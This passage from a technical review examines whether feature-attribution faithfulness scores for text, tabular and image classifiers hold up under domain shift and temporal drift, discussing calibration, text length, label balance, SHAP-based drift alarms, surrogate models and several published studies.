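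Comparing scores with a random baseline doesn't correct for this. The explanation appears to improve if we take the difference from random, but to get worse if we take the ratio. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) uses the ratio, dividing every score by its random baseline. This division would cancel the change in the denominator if the falls in probability stayed fixed, but here they grow by different proportions. For a two-class model, one remedy is to compute the scores from log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), instead of probabilities. Changing T then scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the rationale's comprehensiveness is 0.49 in both rows.

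The argument so far is a derivation, and few studies have measured the effect directly. Carton and colleagues found that a logistic regression on SST had very high normalised scores, which they traced to its low confidence. It often gave probabilities between 0.5 and 0.7, so its outputs for the full text and the empty input were close. But they compared different models on the same data, not one model in two domains. When they varied the regularisation of their logistic regressions, both scores rose with accuracy on all but one dataset, so lower confidence doesn't always determine how the scores change.

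The random scores from the 2022 experiment partly fit the derivation. In seven of the twelve transfers, random comprehensiveness rose and random sufficiency fell, as expected when confidence is lower. In three others, both rose, which needs further explanation.

### Calibration

Chrysostomou and Aletras reported their models' expected calibration error but not their average confidence. This measure sorts predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The Yelp model's error was 2.2 points on Yelp, 8.5 on SST and 7.9 on IMDB, and its random comprehensiveness was higher on both sets of film reviews than on Yelp. Worse calibration does not explain every such rise, because when the IMDB model was tested on Yelp, its calibration error fell from 4.7 to 0.9 and random comprehensiveness still rose from 0.16 to 0.21.

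Worse calibration is therefore not necessary for a rise. Lower confidence could still be responsible in both cases, because a model can become less confident and better calibrated at the same time. The calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which puts a ceiling on average confidence. If we use F1 in place of accuracy, which is reasonable for these balanced datasets, the ceilings are:

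- for the Yelp model, 99.1% on Yelp and 95.3% on SST
- for the IMDB model, 95.8% on IMDB and 91.9% on Yelp

If both models were about as overconfident as these ceilings allow, each model's confidence fell by roughly four points when the domain changed. This is conjecture, because calibration error doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

When a random 20% of tokens is removed, the Yelp model's comprehensiveness is 0.09 on Yelp and 0.20 on SST. A drop of about four percentage points in confidence could be enough to explain this increase. As a rough check, we can treat the average as a single review, assume a probability of 0.50 for the empty input, and use temperature scaling to lower the confidence from 99.1% to 95.3%. The score then rises from 0.09 to 0.20. The close match is partly luck, and something else must also have changed, because the same calculation predicts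 lower sufficiency on SST, but random sufficiency rose from 0.25 to 0.49.

The published calibration errors describe intact reviews, but the faithfulness scores also depend on the model's confidence when words are missing. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) measured calibration on altered inputs for image and tabular classifiers. The error usually grew as more of the input was altered, although one image model had its largest error when little was altered. Ordinary temperature scaling, fitted on intact inputs, sometimes increased the error. For one vision transformer, it raised the largest error from 0.262 to 0.306.

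Decker and colleagues also prove that calibration error affects measured feature importance. They define the value of a set of features as how much including them reduces the model's cross-entropy loss, a standard training penalty. This value equals the information that the model's prediction carries about the label when the other features are altered, plus a term for bias in its prediction from a fully altered input, minus its calibration error on the partly altered inputs. The same words can therefore have different measured values in two models that extract the same information from them. To correct this, Decker and colleagues fit a separate temperature for each level of alteration, but they did not test this method on text.

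### Text length

Two per cent of a 17-token SST sentence is a third of a token, while two per cent of a 247-token IMDB review is about five tokens. Random comprehensiveness at this length is 0.11 for the SST model on SST, which would be impossible if most sentences had lost no tokens, so the experiment must usually have removed at least one, or about 6% of a typical sentence. At the nominal 2%, an SST sentence therefore loses three times as large a share of its text as an IMDB review, but only a fifth as many tokens.

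A random baseline corrects for the number of tokens by removing the same number from the same text, but it can't make a one-token test equivalent to a five-token test. For the SST model on SST, plain attention's comprehensiveness is 0.00 at the 2% length, well below random, and 0.34 at the 20% length, well above random's 0.22.

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) conjectures that models use only a small part of a long text, so most deletions have no effect. This would tend to lower random comprehensiveness on long reviews. In the 2022 scores, however, random comprehensiveness rose both when the SST model moved to the much longer IMDB reviews (0.19 to 0.23) and when the IMDB model moved to SST (0.16 to 0.27). If text length alone determined the score, one of these moves should have lowered it.

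The same thing happened between SST and Yelp and between IMDB and Yelp, whichever dataset in the pair the model was trained on. The test reviews alone can't explain this, so at least part of the cause must be testing a model on text from outside its training domain.

### Label balance

The three Amazon models, by contrast, all had their lowest random comprehensiveness on digital music, with scores of 0.13 for the digital music model, 0.19 for the pantry model and 0.23 for the instrument model. This does look like an effect of the test reviews. Length is an unlikely cause, because digital music reviews average 38 tokens, between pantry's 24 and the instruments' 65. But digital music has the most lopsided labels, with 94% positive reviews compared with 88% for pantry and 87% for instruments.

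Imbalanced labels can affect the scores because the scores depend on what the model predicts for an empty input. A model trained mostly on positive reviews may predict "positive" even when it sees no text. Suppose it gives "positive" a probability of 0.94 on an empty input and 0.99 on a full positive review. The gap is 0.05, so a fall of 0.01 produces a comprehensiveness of 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.20. For a negative review, where "negative" gets 0.03 on an empty input and 0.90 on the full text, the same score requires a fall of 0.17. An average over all reviews mixes these falls of very different sizes, and positive reviews dominate it. This may have happened in the Amazon tests, but Chrysostomou and Aletras did not report the empty-input probabilities needed to check.

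The random baseline is affected by the same default class and mix of reviews, so it partly corrects the level of the scores, but tiny changes still count heavily wherever the denominator is small. Reporting the scores separately for each predicted class would reveal the problem. Label counts can't reliably replace checking the model's prediction on an empty input, since Carton and colleagues trained a model on a dataset with balanced classes and it still developed a strong bias towards one of them.

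### Fragile predictions and concentrated evidence

Out-of-domain predictions may also be more fragile, so that deleting almost any words changes them, partly because texts with missing words are unfamiliar to the model. Random comprehensiveness would then rise and random sufficiency would fall. Lower confidence would produce the same pattern, so either cause could explain the seven transfers that show it.

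The comprehensiveness formula adds to the effect of fragility because it counts only falls in probability. If a random deletion raises the probability by 0.05 half the time and lowers it by 0.05 half the time, the average change is zero, but the average comprehensiveness before normalisation is 0.025. Carton and colleagues found that ignoring the rises made little practical difference for words that people had marked as evidence, but they did not test random deletions in a new domain, where erratic changes seem more likely.

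A random baseline corrects for fragility better than for the other causes, because random deletions also lower a fragile model's predicted probability. The baseline stops helping when the model is extremely fragile. If removing any fifth of a review lowers the probability to its empty-input value, every method, including random, scores 1 for comprehensiveness, and a good ranking scores no better than a useless one.

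A random baseline doesn't correct for how evenly the model relies on the words. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear models whose true attributions are known. Each model has four inputs, all equal to 1, and an output of 1. The first model's weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second's are 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. If we remove the inputs in order of true importance and average the total fall in output after each removal, the first model scores 0.75 and the second 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but the second scores higher because its model depends mainly on one input.

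Removing the inputs in random order gives an expected score of 0.625 for both models, so the perfect explanations beat random by 0.125 and 0.275. Normalising by the empty input doesn't remove the difference either, since removing everything lowers both outputs by 1. Something similar could happen when a film-review classifier is applied to restaurant reviews. If it responds to "amazing" but not to food vocabulary, its evidence becomes concentrated in fewer words, and comprehensiveness could rise without any explanation becoming more accurate. Nobody has shown that this happened in the 2022 experiment.

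Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each score between the worst and best scores that any ordering of the words could achieve. They list the 2022 experiment among eleven studies whose conclusions may be misleading because they compare scores across models. In their own results, rescaling often changed the order of the models but mostly preserved the order of attribution methods within a model, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.99. This suggests that the criticism applies less to scaled attention's first place than to the claim that scores rose out-of-domain.

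### A comparison that would separate the causes

To separate these causes, an experimenter would have to record the predicted class and four probabilities for every review: those for the full text, the rationale only, the text with the rationale removed, and an empty input. Averages of the final scores are not enough, because a few reviews with small denominators can dominate them.

Confidence is the easiest cause to isolate. Researchers could run the Yelp model on Yelp reviews, keep the word rankings fixed, and raise the temperature until average confidence matched the model's confidence on SST. The decisions, reviews and explanations would stay the same, so any change in the scores would come from confidence alone. If random comprehensiveness rose from 0.12 to about the 0.17 observed on SST, lower confidence would be enough to explain the rise. Repeating the calculation with log-odds would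 check this result.

To control for length, they could select Yelp reviews as short as SST sentences and remove fixed numbers of tokens as well as fixed percentages. To balance the labels, they could draw equal numbers of reviews from each class. The digital music test set has 601 negative reviews, so a balanced sample could have about 1,800. Rescaling the scores by the best and worst orderings would address concentrated evidence, but it takes about ten minutes for each 512-token text on the hardware that Edin and colleagues used.

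Testing for fragility to deleted words requires training a second model. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) adds a copy of each training text with at least half of its tokens removed at random and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets and made the models much more robust to deletions. If, after matching for confidence, random comprehensiveness rose less out of domain for a model trained this way than for the original, fragility would be the likely cause of the difference. That would help explain the original model's scores but not correct them, because the retrained model may rely on different words.

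Researchers would then need to test each model on every dataset in its group, using several random seeds. If faithfulness scores still rose after all the matching, and did so in both directions between two domains, that would be much better evidence that a change of domain itself affects faithfulness.

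## Testing whether explanations hold as data change over time

The data a model receives can move outside its training domain over time. Reviewers in 2021 wrote about different things from reviewers in 2015, and a classifier trained on the older reviews has to handle both. In the cross-domain review experiment, text length and label balance often changed along with the subject. Splitting one dataset by date keeps the source and task the same, which is closer to what happens to a deployed model.

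### How to run the test

1. Sort the examples by date and choose a cut-off. Train the model only on examples from before the cut-off, and hold some of those back as a test set from the training period.
2. Divide the later examples into consecutive periods of similar size.
3. Keep the model, the attribution method and its settings fixed, including any reference input. Explain the predictions in each period and score the explanations.
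4. Score random importance values in each period too, and compare the method with the random score from the same period.
5. Retrain the model on newer data and repeat the scoring. If people will go on using explanations from the old model, score those on the retrained model as well.

A random split into training and test data doesn't work here, because the model would train on examples from every period, including the latest. The random baseline must be scored on the same period as the explanations, because its score can also change over time, as it did between domains. Faithfulness scores don't use correct labels, so a team can score explanations on last month's data long before it knows how accurate the model was.

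### Text classifiers on later data

Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022) carried out the fixed-model part of this test in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*. They fine-tuned BERT-base on six English datasets: news articles sorted by topic (AG News), two collections of fact-checked claims (X-FACT and FactCheck), and three sets of reviews (Yelp, Amazon digital music and Amazon pantry goods). They tested each model on one test set from its training period and two later ones. For FactCheck, the training data end in May 2019 and the later test sets run from then to July 2021.

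Zhao and colleagues compared eight attribution methods: the five from the cross-domain experiment, plus LIME, GradientSHAP and DeepLiftSHAP. GradientSHAP estimates SHAP values from gradients at random points between the input and a set of reference inputs, and DeepLiftSHAP averages DeepLift scores over several references. They divided every score by the random score on the same test set, so a ratio of 1 means the method did no better than random.

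Faithfulness did not consistently fall where F1 fell, contrary to what the researchers expected. From the training period to the latest test set, the sufficiency ratio rose in 20 of 48 cases (eight methods on six datasets), fell in 24 and stayed the same in 4. The comprehensiveness ratio rose in 13 and fell in 35. On AG News, comprehensiveness rose for seven of the eight methods even though F1 dropped by 3.6 points. It fell for seven of the eight on FactCheck, where F1 rose by 2.4 points.

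These are the ratios for scaled attention, the best method overall, in the training period and in the latest test set:

| Dataset | F1 | Sufficiency ratio | Comprehensiveness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 89.1 → 85.5 | 1.51 → 1.49 | 2.95 → 3.08 |
| X-FACT | 38.2 → 38.2 | 1.16 → 1.14 | 1.64 → 1.58 |
| FactCheck | 71.1 → 73.5 | 2.80 → 1.26 | 2.85 → 1.06 |
| Digital music | 69.3 → 58.2 | 1.31 → 1.16 | 2.71 → 2.52 |
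| Pantry | 69.6 → 68.1 | 2.18 → 2.06 | 2.14 → 2.12 |
| Yelp | 60.3 → 61.0 | 2.16 → 2.39 | 2.52 → 2.27 |

Scaled attention came first on both scores in all six training-period tests. On the later test sets it came first in 21 of 24 comparisons, and all three exceptions were on FactCheck. As in the cross-domain experiment, someone who tested the methods on data from the training period would usually have chosen the method that scored best on the later data.

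Several popular methods did much worse. The next table covers the twelve later test sets:

| Method | Range of sufficiency ratios | Above random | Range of comprehensiveness ratios | Above random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled attention | 1.14–2.39 | 12 of 12 | 0.99–3.08 | 11 of 12 |
| DeepLift | 0.48–1.39 | 2 of 12 | 0.83–1.41 | 7 of 12 |
| LIME | 0.56–1.24 | 6 of 12 | 0.73–1.43 | 7 of 12 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.81–1.00 | 0 of 12 | 0.86–1.19 | 5 of 12 |

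Most of these failures have little to do with time. LIME's sufficiency on pantry reviews was 0.57 times the random score in the training period and 0.56 times in the latest reviews. DeepLift's on digital music went from 0.51 to 0.49. A test within the training period would have been enough to reject both methods for those models.

The worrying case is FactCheck, where F1 in the first later test set was within half a point of its training-period value, but the comprehensiveness ratio of scaled attention had dropped from 2.85 to 0.99. Removing the highlighted words therefore lowered the model's confidence no more than removing random words did. Someone monitoring only accuracy would not have noticed this change.

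Changes in the explanations are harder to judge, because Zhao and colleagues published ratios without the random scores they divided by. Sufficiency can't exceed 1, so a ratio of 2.80 means that random words scored at most 0.36 in the training period. If random words had scored 0.75 on the later claims, no method could have had a ratio above 1.33, however faithful it was. Some of the 35 falls in comprehensiveness may also come from lower confidence, which shrank the ratio in the temperature-scaling example. But lower confidence would not normally take a method from nearly three times the random score to just below it.

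In Zhao and colleagues' FactCheck test, the words that scaled attention picked most often included "web", "site" and "published" in the training period, and "video", "social" and "post" in the latest claims. They take this as a sign that the rationales reflect a change in how misinformation spreads. The claims may have changed in this way, but the highlighted words are weak evidence about the model, because their comprehensiveness on the latest claims was only 1.06 times the random score.

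Zhao and colleagues conclude that sufficiency can't be trusted on later data and is doubtful even in the training period. They trained a second classifier to reproduce the first one's predictions from the rationale alone. On the later Yelp reviews, it matched about 80% of the predictions with DeepLift's rationales and only 55% with those from input times gradient, although input times gradient had the higher sufficiency (about 1.6 times random, against 1.4 for DeepLift). These results conflict, but the two tests measure different things. The second classifier can learn to use any word that correlates with a prediction, including words that the first classifier ignored. Its success therefore shows that DeepLift's rationales contain information about the prediction, but not that the first classifier relied on them.

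Zhao and colleagues also trained models on random samples from each dataset's whole date range and tested them on held-out examples from that range. For digital music reviews, DeepLift's sufficiency was 1.81 times the random baseline with this model and 0.51 times with the model trained only on earlier reviews. For scaled attention, the ratios were 3.19 and 1.31. No method's sufficiency ratio changed nearly as much when the model trained on earlier reviews was tested on later ones. The test sets differed as well as the models, so retraining may not be the whole cause, but a faithfulness score for one version of a model can't be assumed to hold for the next.

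### Old explanations and retrained models

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026), an October preprint, studies both a fixed model and retrained ones on card payments. The data contain about 590,000 transactions, and 3 to 4% of those in the later periods are fraudulent. Ozechi trained a model on the earliest 60% of the data and split the rest by date into four equal windows.

The model is an Isolation Forest, which looks for unusual records without using fraud labels. It splits the data at random on one feature at a time, and records that take few splits to isolate get high anomaly scores. The attribution method, ExIFFI, follows a record through the splits and credits the feature used in each. A split that narrows 1,000 records to 10 gives its feature a weight of 100, while one that narrows them to 900 gives a weight of 1.1.

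Ozechi measured fidelity, his term for faithfulness, by replacing the five highest-scoring features of a transaction with their median values from the training period and recording the relative change in the anomaly score. For the fixed model, the average change fell by 9.1% over four windows, from 3.49% to 3.37%, 3.27% and then 3.17%. The ordering of the features was fairly stable, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.83 between neighbouring windows.

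Ozechi attributes the decline to drift, but the results for the retrained models make this uncertain. He trained four more forests, each on one of the later windows, and applied all of them to every window. If explanations got worse as the data moved away from the training data, the forest trained on the fourth window should have had its highest fidelity there. Instead, its fidelity was 3.06% in the first window and 2.89% in the fourth, its lowest. All five models had their highest fidelity in the first window. Something about those transactions may make their anomaly scores easier to change.

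A random control in each window would help settle this. Ozechi compared ExIFFI with random selection, and replacing the features ExIFFI chose had 23.8 times as large an effect for one feature and 12.2 times for twenty. This is strong evidence that the method finds features that matter to the model. But he doesn't report the fixed model's random result for each window, so readers can't tell whether the effect of replacing random features also shrank by 9%.

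The study also covers only one dataset, one kind of detector and one attribution method, as Ozechi acknowledges. He infers that there was no concept drift because two statistical tests found no significant change in how the features relate to fraud. But a non-significant result doesn't show that nothing changed, and with so few fraudulent transactions the tests could easily miss a moderate change. A missed change would matter more for his account of detection, where the fixed model's F1 fell from 0.27 to 0.20, than for fidelity. Neither the forest nor the fidelity score uses the labels, so a change in what counts as fraud could affect them only if the transactions themselves changed too. Detection and fidelity also fell together, so his data contain no example of explanations failing while detection held steady.

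Ozechi's most useful result is about reusing old explanations after a model is replaced. An organisation may, for instance, keep an explanation on file to justify flagging a payment. Ozechi took the features that the original model's explanations had marked as important, replaced their values with medians, and measured how much a retrained model's score changed. This had 72 to 77% of the effect of replacing the features marked by fresh explanations, and about 14 to 16 times the effect of replacing random features. The percentage did not trend downward over the four windows (75, 72, 77 and 72%).

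Ozechi concludes that an old explanation loses a fixed amount of precision when the model changes, and that explanations should be regenerated after every update. The advice is sound, but drift may not be causing the loss. Two forests trained on the same data could disagree about the top features, as did the BERT classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. If much of the loss came from retraining itself, it would stay about the same while the data kept changing, which is what he found. Training a second forest on the original data and measuring how well explanations carry over to it would show how much of the loss comes from retraining. Ozechi also describes the retrained models inconsistently, in one place as trained on a single window and in another as trained on all the data up to that window. In the second case, they would share 60 to 86% of their training data with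 the original model, so good transfer would be less surprising.

Regenerating every stored explanation can take a lot of computation. *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2022) shows how to find many of the outdated ones without computing any attributions. The argument applies to methods such as SHAP, whose attributions for an input add up to the model's output minus a baseline value. Suppose a credit model gave an applicant 0.70 against a baseline of 0.40, so the attributions summed to 0.30. After an update, the same applicant gets 0.62 and the baseline is still 0.40. The attributions must now sum to 0.22, so at least one of the old ones is wrong.

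The check can show that an old explanation is out of date, but not that it is still right. If the applicant still gets 0.70, the attributions still sum to 0.30, but the update could have moved most of the credit from income to age. Checking every past input after every update also takes a lot of computation, so Haug and colleagues look for changes among groups of similar inputs instead.

Developers can also try to make explanations change less when they retrain a model. According to *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023), smoother activation functions and stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduce these changes in neural networks for tabular data, with little loss of accuracy. This helps anyone who has already given out explanations, but an explanation that stays stable may still be unfaithful to the model.

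### Changes in attributions as a drift alarm

Attributions can also reveal that the data have changed. Correct labels often arrive late or never, which makes accuracy hard to monitor. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) proposes monitoring the distribution of SHAP values instead. The method computes SHAP values for held-out data from the training period and for new data, then trains a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model is using its features much as before. Otherwise, the classifier's coefficients show which features' attributions have shifted.

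They give an example with a model that adds two features, f(x) = x₁ + x₂. In the training data, x₁ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2. In the new data the ranges are swapped. For this model, a feature's SHAP value is its distance from its training average, which is 0.5 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂:

| Data | x₁ | x₂ | Prediction | SHAP value of x₁ | SHAP value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
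| Training | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| New | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 3 | 0.5 to 1.5 | −1.5 to −0.5 |

The predictions have exactly the same distribution in both periods, so a monitor that tracked only predictions would detect no change. But the SHAP values from the two periods overlap only at the end points.

Monitoring the inputs would also have detected this shift. But SHAP values aren't affected by features the model doesn't use, so monitoring them avoids false alarms when an irrelevant column changes. Mougan and colleagues also show that SHAP values can reveal a change in the correlation between two features. With 50,000 records, tests on each feature separately detected no change, while tests on the SHAP values found very strong evidence of one. The comparison slightly favors SHAP values, because testing one feature at a time can't detect a change in correlation,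 and a joint test on the inputs might have detected it.

None of this measures whether the explanations are faithful. In the two-feature example, the alarm goes off even though the SHAP values describe the model perfectly in both periods. If the correct answer is still x₁ + x₂, the predictions are also as accurate as before. Random importance values are useless as explanations, but they would never set off the alarm because their distribution is the same in every period. The alarm can also miss a failing model. If the inputs stay the same but the correct answer changes to x₁ − x₂, the model makes large errors while its predictions and SHAP values stay the same.

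Recent work adds some practical reasons for caution:

- In *FMMO* (2026), the five most important features of a random forest and their average SHAP values stayed the same under a covariate shift that another detector caught. The shift may not have affected the model's behaviour, in which case the silence was correct, but a user could not have known that from the SHAP values.
- In a simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 without a reliable signal from any of the monitors that worked without labels.
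- *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026), an October preprint, points out that earlier work on attribution alarms had not tested whether they go off before a model fails, or how long before.

An attribution alarm is therefore best used to decide when to repeat the date-based test. It takes little extra computation if the system already computes SHAP values for its users.

*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) explains a change in a model's average prediction by attributing it to shifts in the make-up of the data. Suppose a loan model approves 80% of employed applicants and 30% of the others. If the share of employed applicants rises from 50% to 70%, the approval rate rises from 55% to 65%, and the whole increase is due to the larger share of employed applicants. When several shares change, SHAPSHIFT applies the Shapley calculation to those changes instead of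 to features.

For a decision tree, SHAPSHIFT accounts for the whole change in the average prediction. When Bewley and colleagues compared low-income and high-income areas of California, a tree's average predicted house price rose by $60,400. More than half of the rise came from more homes having over six rooms and fewer of those homes having more than one bedroom. For a forest of trees, SHAPSHIFT describes the change through a single tree and reports how much is left unexplained. In a forest of 100 trees that predicted whether tumours were malignant, the unexplained part ranged from 0.4% to 31.2% depending on the tree, and SHAPSHIFT picks the tree that leaves the least unexplained. A small remainder can also arise when errors in different branches cancel out, so it doesn't guarantee that the chosen tree resembles the forest. Because SHAPSHIFT explains a change in an average, it can't show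 why the model rejected a particular applicant or whether an attribution for that applicant is faithful.

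## Testing image attributions, surrogate models and learned feature dictionaries on new data

Most of the evidence so far concerns explanations that highlight words. People also explain models with heat maps over images, simple models that imitate complex ones, and dictionaries of features learned from a network's internal activations. Researchers have found problems with all three on new data, but their experiments differ in whether they change the model, the data or both.

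### Heat maps from a model trained on other images

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested whether image attributions can reveal that a model is working outside its training domain. Adebayo and colleagues used 15 attribution methods to explain several networks' predictions on the same images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. One network was trained on Fashion-MNIST. The others were trained on handwritten digits, on photographs of birds and dogs, or on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They then compared these other networks' attribution maps with those for the clothing network.

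They measured how alike the maps looked with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical maps, and compared the order of the pixels with Spearman's rank correlation. These are some of the results:

| Method | Digit network: appearance | Digit network: ranking | ImageNet network: appearance | ImageNet network: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
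| Input times gradient | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| LIME | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The digit network can only output digits, so it cannot recognise a shirt. Yet its Integrated Gradients map for a picture of a shirt looks much like the clothing network's, so a person looking at the map would have little reason to suspect that the model was the wrong one. The rankings do differ, but seeing this requires an in-domain model for comparison, and anyone who had one would use it instead of the digit network.

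Two maps can look alike even when their pixel rankings are unrelated. With Integrated Gradients, one possible reason is that both networks have large positive or negative scores along the edges of the shirt, but the positive ones are in different places.

In the review experiment, by contrast, Integrated Gradients and input times gradient gave strongly correlated rankings for models from different domains. The two results may be compatible, because the image networks did different tasks, while the review classifiers shared a task and a pretrained model. Some of the disagreement might appear even between two clothing networks with different random starting points, as with the reviews.

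Guided Backpropagation shows why agreement between models can be a bad sign. The method discards negative signals as it passes importance back through the network. When Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in the upper layers of an ImageNet network, the method's maps hardly changed. Its rankings may therefore agree across networks partly because they don't depend much on what the networks have learned.

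Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. The participants saw pictures of dogs with the model's predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model for sale. When the dogs were from breeds the model had not trained on, participants rejected the model because its labels were wrong, not because of the maps. Checking labels doesn't help much when people need the model because they don't know the right label themselves. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that participants might rely less on labels in a task they know nothing about.

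The maps were more informative about a model that had learned to rely on backgrounds. In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues put every training bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The classifier was 97% accurate on backgrounds with no animal in them, and the maps highlighted the backgrounds. A developer could infer from this that the model would fail on birds photographed elsewhere. But participants shown a dog-breed model with the same kind of fault did not firmly reject it. With Integrated Gradients, their median rating was 3, the same as for a normal model, although most of them noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture.

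### Rankings on photographs and medical images

Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026), compared 11 attribution methods on ImageNet and ten sets of medical images. They used ResNet-50 (a convolutional network), ViT-Base (a transformer) and CLIP (a transformer that learned to match images with captions). They ranked the methods on six scores and averaged the ranks, so a lower average is better.

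The methods' ranking changed a great deal between datasets. With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the activations in a late layer, had the best average rank on ImageNet (2.67) and the worst on CT scans (7.78). The ranking also depended on the model. On eye images, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, came first with ResNet-50 and second to last with ViT-Base.

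Kowsar and colleagues changed the models along with the images. For ImageNet, they used standard pretrained weights. For the medical images, they used models that other researchers had already trained or adapted on medical data. They also scored only the images that a model classified correctly. The benchmark therefore compares datasets, each with a model prepared for that kind of image. It suggests that a ranking for one imaging task may not hold for another, but it doesn't show whether a method chosen in-domain still works when a model trained on one hospital's scans is given another hospital's. Kowsar and colleagues warn that their recommendations may not hold under distribution shift.

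Some of the changes in order may also be noise. The benchmark includes, as a lower bound, a version of Integrated Gradients that follows random directions. This version came last on ImageNet with all three models, but it beat Grad-CAM on CT scans with ResNet-50. The average ranks for those scans were all between 4.83 and 7.78, not far from the 6 expected if all 11 methods were equally good, though averaging over three sets of scans also narrows the range.

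The ranks have other weaknesses:

- Two of the six scores should measure different things, one the model's confidence and the other whether its classification is correct. Their published values are identical, so one measurement counts twice.
- The summary puts Grad-CAM first for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but the detailed results put Guided Backpropagation first.
- On two medical datasets, ResNet-50 put practically every image in one class, and both of the duplicated scores were 0.500 for every method.
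- The average includes a score for how little a map changes when the image changes slightly, which is not a measure of faithfulness.

The individual scores are easier to interpret. Insertion, which resembles sufficiency, reveals the most important pixels first and measures how quickly the model's confidence recovers. Deletion, which resembles comprehensiveness, removes them first and measures how quickly confidence falls. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score of the 11 methods and the worst deletion score, worse even than that of the random-direction method. The choice of score can therefore reverse a ranking even on the same data.

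### Linear models that imitate a network

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complex one, so that people can study the simple one instead. LIME fits a surrogate around a single input, while a global surrogate covers a whole dataset. Fitting one requires no correct answers. The developer runs the network f on many inputs, records its outputs, and chooses the linear model g that comes closest to them on average:

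$$g = \arg\min_{g'\ \text{linear}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\bigl[(f(x) - g'(x))^2\bigr]$$

Here D is the distribution of inputs. The usual score for the fit, often called fidelity, is the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x) - g(x))^2\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

A score of 1 means that the surrogate imitates the network perfectly, 0 means that it does no better than always guessing the network's average output, and a negative score means that it does worse.

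The best surrogate depends on D. Suppose the network computes f(x) = x², and the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best straight line is g(x) = x − 1/6, with a fidelity of 0.94. For inputs between 1 and 2, the same line has a fidelity of −0.77, because it was fitted to a different part of the curve. A line refitted to the new range would have a fidelity of 0.99, so a straight line can still describe the network well there.

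Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, ran a test of this kind on California house prices. Eshbaugh trained a small neural network and a linear surrogate on the middle 80% of the data by income, then tested both on the bottom and top tenths. The errors in the table are root mean squared errors against the true prices:

| Incomes | Fidelity | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
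| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Bottom 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Top 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

In the top tenth, the network's error rose by almost 80%, and the linear surrogate predicted prices better than the network did. Fidelity stayed about the same. Like the faithfulness scores for text, it is calculated without the correct answers, so it didn't show that the network had become much less accurate.

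The surrogate's lower error does not make it a better explanation of the network. When the network badly overestimates a price and the surrogate gets it right, the surrogate has failed to reproduce the mistake that someone may need explained. The lower error could still be a reason to use the linear surrogate instead of the network to predict prices for those homes.

In the bottom tenth, the network's error barely changed but fidelity fell by more than half. Eshbaugh concludes that the network is highly nonlinear there. As in the x² example, the network could instead be close to linear in that range but with a different slope. The fidelity formula also divides by the variation in the network's outputs, so if predicted prices vary less among the poorest areas, the same surrogate error produces a lower score. Refitting the surrogate on the bottom tenth and comparing the errors directly would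 help distinguish these explanations.

Even in-domain, surrogates can also miss a small part of a network's behaviour that matters a lot for accuracy. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, Eshbaugh's linear surrogate had a fidelity of 0.92 to the network. The network accounted for 87% of the variation in real costs, but the surrogate accounted for only 67%, less than the 78% for a linear model trained directly on the costs.

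### Simplified transformers

When a network and its surrogate are both tested on new data, it can be hard to tell which one is failing. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) reduces this problem by including new data on which the original network still works well.

They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. It does this by comparing a vector for the current position, called a query, with a vector for each earlier position, called a key. Better matches get larger attention weights.

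Researchers often study such vectors by reducing them to a few dimensions. Friedman and colleagues did this with queries and keys from 1,000 training sequences, keeping only the main directions. They then ran the model with the reduced vectors and checked whether it still made the same predictions.

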